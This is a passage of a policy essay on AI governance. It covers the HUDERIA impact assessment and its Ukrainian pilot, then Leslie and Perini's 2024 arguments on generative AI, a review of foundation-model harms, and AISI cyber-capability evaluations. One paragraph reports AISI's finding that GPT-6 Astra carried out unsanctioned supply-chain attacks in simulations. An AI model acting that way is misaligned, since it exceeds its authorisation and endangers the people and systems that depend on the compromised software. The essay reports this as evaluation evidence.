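More is public about Ukraine, where the Ministry of Digital Transformation ran a pilot with companies in 2024 and 2025. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes the pilot. The ministry opened with a national webinar in September 2024 and gave each company a mentor with a legal focus. The products included a video analytics platform, a fitness app that uses computer vision, a tool that fills in doctors' reports, and assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma.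 Several of these could cause serious harm if they failed, so the companies were a reasonable test of the impact assessment.

The participants asked for guidance on checking compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside the assessment, basic training in human rights, and more worked examples to help them judge how severe a harm would be for different groups. The adopted method is less helpful with the last request than the 2021 proposal, which had a table defining four levels of gravity. The score built on that table had faults, but a company could at least compare its own case with the definitions.

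Leslie and Klymchuk consider the pilot a success. Both are close to the work. Leslie led the Turing proposal, and Klymchuk advises Ukraine's deputy minister on international AI policy. They write that mentors helped turn abstract criteria into design decisions, but they do not describe any decision that changed or any product that a company delayed or dropped. The companies' requests are more informative than their praise, because people promoting a method have little reason to invent complaints about it. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services in its AI Sandbox, a support programme for companies developing AI, which suggests that it found the pilot useful enough to continue.

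The Council of Europe has also begun to train people. The first HUDERIA Academy, in June 2025, brought about 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives to Strasbourg, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*. The course centres on two days of practice on a model case, which the Council of Europe and the Turing Institute develop together. This should help with the participants' second request. But every company in the Ukrainian pilot had a mentor, so it is unclear how well a team would manage with only a short course or only the published text.

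### Flexibility for states and for project teams

A developer could skip HUDERIA's engagement element, pick a lenient way of rating risk, leave out whatever else was inconvenient and still claim to have used HUDERIA, because nothing in the text would make the claim false. The COBRA resources expressly set no minimum standards. Leslie and Klymchuk suggest that companies could use HUDERIA as a signal to attract responsible investment, but the signal would be of little use to investors unless they knew which parts a company had completed and how.

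Still, there are good reasons for flexibility. Pak argues that national authorities are better placed to make the policy choices because they understand their own political, economic and social conditions. A heavy procedure would also waste effort on systems that pose little risk, and a compulsory risk index number would have spread the 2021 formula's faults to every country that used it. Governments that already have an assessment process can adopt the parts they lack, which may be why the method interests countries well outside Europe. At the April 2026 meeting, South Korea and Egypt both stressed that it is important to align national approaches with models such as HUDERIA.

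Pak's argument is about states, but the adopted text gives much of the same freedom to project teams. The authorities "or, where applicable, the AI project teams responsible for the system" choose the risk method and have the final say on how to engage stakeholders. A government that chooses a lighter procedure has to defend that choice to its parliament and courts, but a company that decides its own product needs no public engagement may not have to defend that to anyone. The workbooks share this weakness. Knowledge of local conditions does not justify leaving the decision about public engagement to the company.

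A state could keep its own flexibility while limiting the team's by making engagement compulsory above a set level of risk and requiring teams to publish their reasons for omitting any element. Public procurement is probably the easiest place to start, because a government can make a completed assessment a condition of a contract without waiting for anyone to ratify a treaty. The steering committee could include a model clause for this in its procurement guidelines.

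## Perini's published arguments on generative AI

In 2024 Perini published two papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. One argues that governments were unprepared when companies released it to the public. The other argues that the most prominent international discussions that followed paid too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes and too little to harms already happening.

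### Why governments were unprepared

In *Future Shock*, Leslie and Perini (2024) describe an international crisis in AI policy and governance. The article is the best guide to Perini's own views, because David Leslie is her only co-author on it. Its title comes from a 1970 book by Alvin Toffler and refers to the trouble societies have adapting to very fast change.

They define the crisis as a mismatch between growing public concern about the hasty commercial release of generative AI and governments' lack of effective rules to deal with the hazards. This needs explaining, because companies, academics, governments and civil society groups around the world had spent years developing standards and policies for responsible AI.

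Leslie and Perini blame authorities that did not fully enforce existing laws on personal data and intellectual property, regulators that lacked the capacity to deal with AI, and a process for writing trustworthy AI standards that was not very democratic. They also blame companies for "ethics washing", or advertising ethical principles to avoid binding rules, and some governments for helping them by deregulating.

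The rest of the explanation is about growth. Developers trained larger and larger models on more data with more computing power. The data became too vast to inspect properly, the models became harder to understand, and new abilities emerged as they grew. Companies then quickly built these models into products, which exposed far more people to the problems and created new opportunities for misuse. A fault in a widely used model could also spread to everything that depended on it.

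Growth on this scale is expensive, and a few large technology companies came to control the data, computing power and skills it requires. Leslie and Perini argue that these companies set the direction and pace for everyone else, and that market pressure made them hurry.

A council that followed the Turing workbooks would soon run into these problems when it tried to record where a system's data came from. It might buy a chatbot built on a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The supplier may refuse to describe the training data, or may not know much about them if it rents the model from another company. A well-staffed regulator might be able to demand answers, but the council probably cannot.

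Most of the remedies that follow from this diagnosis are fairly ordinary. Governments could enforce data protection and copyright law against model developers, pay for technical staff at regulators and give the public more say in standards. These would be worth doing even if "crisis" is too strong a word. Concentration is harder to fix. Even if regulators had plenty of engineers, there might still be only a handful of companies able to build the most capable models, and detailed rules could even help those companies, since they can best afford to comply.

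The article introduced a set of policy papers in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Queen Mary University of London reported that panellists at the papers' launch in June 2024 called for international cooperation, investment in AI safety research and regulation that puts the public good first. Few people would disagree with these proposals, but they would not help a minister decide what to fund.

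### Fourteen kinds of harm

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the harms of these models. Perini is third of the twelve authors and one of three credited as equal lead authors.

The researchers chose eight papers and followed their references and citations until they had 64. They then searched five academic databases and kept 114 papers, 11 of which they already had. This made a total of 167, the newest from October 2023. They took keywords from each abstract and grouped them into 14 categories. They also recorded whether the harms affected individuals, society or the biosphere, meaning the natural environment and the people and animals that depend on it. The table shows how many papers they placed at each level, and a paper can count more than once.

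| Category of harm | Individual | Social | Biospheric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Unreliable performance | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | 27 | 0 |
| Privacy | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Systemic social and economic harms | 18 | 24 | 1 |
| Legal and regulatory violations | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Environmental effects | 8 | 8 | 19 |
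| Misuse | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Lock-in and opacity | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Overdependency on AI systems | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Data quality and collection | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Value misalignment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Extreme or catastrophic harms | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An individual harm might be a chatbot leaking someone's private details. Social harms fall on groups and institutions. Abubakar Abid and two co-authors, for example, found that prompts containing the word "Muslim" led a language model to produce text about violence, which can feed hostility towards Muslims who have never used the model. Biospheric harms include the damage from mining metals for computer chips and the heavy use of water to cool data centres.

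The levels help trace how one problem leads to others. Engineers worry that text written by chatbots will end up in the training data of later models and make them worse. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues accept this but add that the same text makes the public information democracies depend on less trustworthy, a social harm that an engineer might miss. They want governments and developers to match each remedy to the level at which the harm occurs, so a technical filter would not be enough.

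The levels are less useful for sorting papers. The individual and social counts for bias, misinformation and legal violations are identical, so we learn almost nothing about those papers from the distinction. The table also places all 19 papers on misuse at the biospheric level, including those on surveillance and violent content, which looks like a copying error from the row above.

### The "visibility gap"

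Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also argue that a "visibility gap" separates the harms researchers have documented from the risks that dominate international policy. Their main examples are the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say prioritised technical safety and speculative risks of catastrophe. Only 2 of the 167 papers they reviewed were about extreme or catastrophic harms.

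The count is weak evidence for the gap. The team measured what academics wrote about but did not do the same for summit documents or government policies, so it had nothing to compare the count with. Its database search also left out books, opinion pieces and reports from outside academic publishing, where a good deal of writing on catastrophic risk appears. And the category is narrow, because the team put biological misuse and technology with military applications under "misuse", and some kinds of cyberattack under "cybersecurity". A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that only two papers dealt with anything severe.

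Even a perfect count would show only how much attention each risk receives, and a risk may be neglected because it is unimportant or because people have made a mistake. The authors say they use the papers only to indicate the range of concerns, but they conclude that the findings reveal which areas need urgent attention.

Their case is better without the numbers. There is ample evidence that AI systems discriminate, leak data and produce falsehoods. The people who suffer most are rarely included when governments and companies make decisions, a complaint the data justice project also raised. If ministers spend a summit on extinction, a company can agree with everything they say without changing the product it sells. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further and argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may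 be a fair criticism of those people, but it doesn't affect whether the risk is real.

Some independent evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe affected policy. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to claims of a threat to humanity. Showing that present harms received less attention as a result would also require evidence that the government dropped or delayed work on them because of the change. The UK also did not become especially strict. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe it as less cautious than the EU, more willing than the United States to address risks, and a leader in coordinating safety work.

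Cheung's finding also poses a slight problem for *Future Shock*, because Leslie and Perini describe a crisis too, though theirs is about corporate power and absent regulators rather than extinction. If a sense of crisis can push governments into hasty choices, their account could have the same effect.

### Why severe risks need early attention

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues want risk assessment to be based on "robust evidence that is observable". But they also note that indirect harms are hard to detect and may go unnoticed for years, and they treat this as a reason to take them more seriously. The same reasoning applies to severe risks from capable models. If a harm would be very large and hard to reverse, governments should look for signs of it before it happens, even though the early evidence will be incomplete.

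Cyberattacks are the best current example. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

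The institute also tests whether a model can carry out every step of an attack without human help on simulated networks that experts build. AISI acknowledges that these networks lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected real network, so a model that succeeds in the simulation might still fail against a company with those protections.

Tests on real software and hardware also show a large improvement. In Irregular's security evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

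The paper's 2024 categories don't fit unsanctioned attacks by a model well. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models did. These attacks compromise software that the real target relies on. The paper's definition of cybersecurity mostly concerns attacks on the model itself, and its definition of value misalignment covers a chatbot whose output clashes with its user's values.

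This shows that a dangerous AI ability can grow a great deal within months, faster than most legislatures can pass a law, though it doesn't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. A government that waited for damage before testing would have had very little time to prepare.

Some of this evidence came from AISI, a national safety institute. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *'Frontier AI,' Power, and the Public Interest*, an article that Perini did not co-write, list "light-touch" institutes of this kind among the disappointing results of the 2023 initiatives. AISI cannot order a company to do anything by publishing a test, but without it the public would know less about what these models can do and would depend more on the companies for the information.

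The two sides are closer than the 2024 papers suggest. At the June 2024 launch, Leslie himself said that the possible use of generative AI as a weapon needed immediate attention. *Future Shock*, Queen Mary University of London's page about the event, lists among the contributors Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist well known for warning about catastrophic risks. A cyberattack on a hospital would harm patients now, whether or not anyone calls it a frontier risk. Independent testing, incident reports and regulators with technical staff would help with both kinds of harm. But the dispute still has practical consequences, because the two compete for money and legislative time.

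### The diagnosis in 2026

Later research supports the complaint about weak enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had bodies to evaluate AI, but that almost nothing in their law depended on those bodies' findings. It also found that no one had a complete picture of AI incidents. The study recorded the bodies' powers but not their staff or budgets, so it does not show whether regulators are better equipped than in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than 40% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for testing and auditing AI systems.

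The EU has gone further than most by passing a general law, the AI Act. Its duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment, education and public benefits, where many of the harms in the 2024 review occur. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Anyone an automated recruitment system treats unfairly in the meantime will have to rely on older laws.

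This supports *Future Shock* more than it supports the claim about a visibility gap. The delay had little to do with fear of extinction. It was part of an effort to simplify the EU's digital rules, which fits Leslie and Perini's complaint about deregulation. The same amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so legislators can still act quickly on a present harm when it is easy to understand and has few defenders.

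"Future shock" may therefore no longer be the right name for the problem, since it suggests that change came too fast for governments to respond. EU legislators had already written the high-risk rules when they chose to postpone them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) similarly blames politics rather than a lack of foresight for the danger that international AI governance will fail. It adds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on such governance. The Framework Convention, for example, is still not in force. However, in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, most of the experts who responded thought that AI would outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade.

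Events in the United States fit the 2024 account less well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) describes the outcome.

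Leslie and Perini's view that a few companies set the pace needs some revision after this. Concentration may even have helped the government, because it had only one company to deal with. But the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, so companies and citizens have no statute to consult about when the government may block a model or what a developer must do to restore it. The public has little say in when the US government withdraws models, just as it had little say in when companies released them in 2024.
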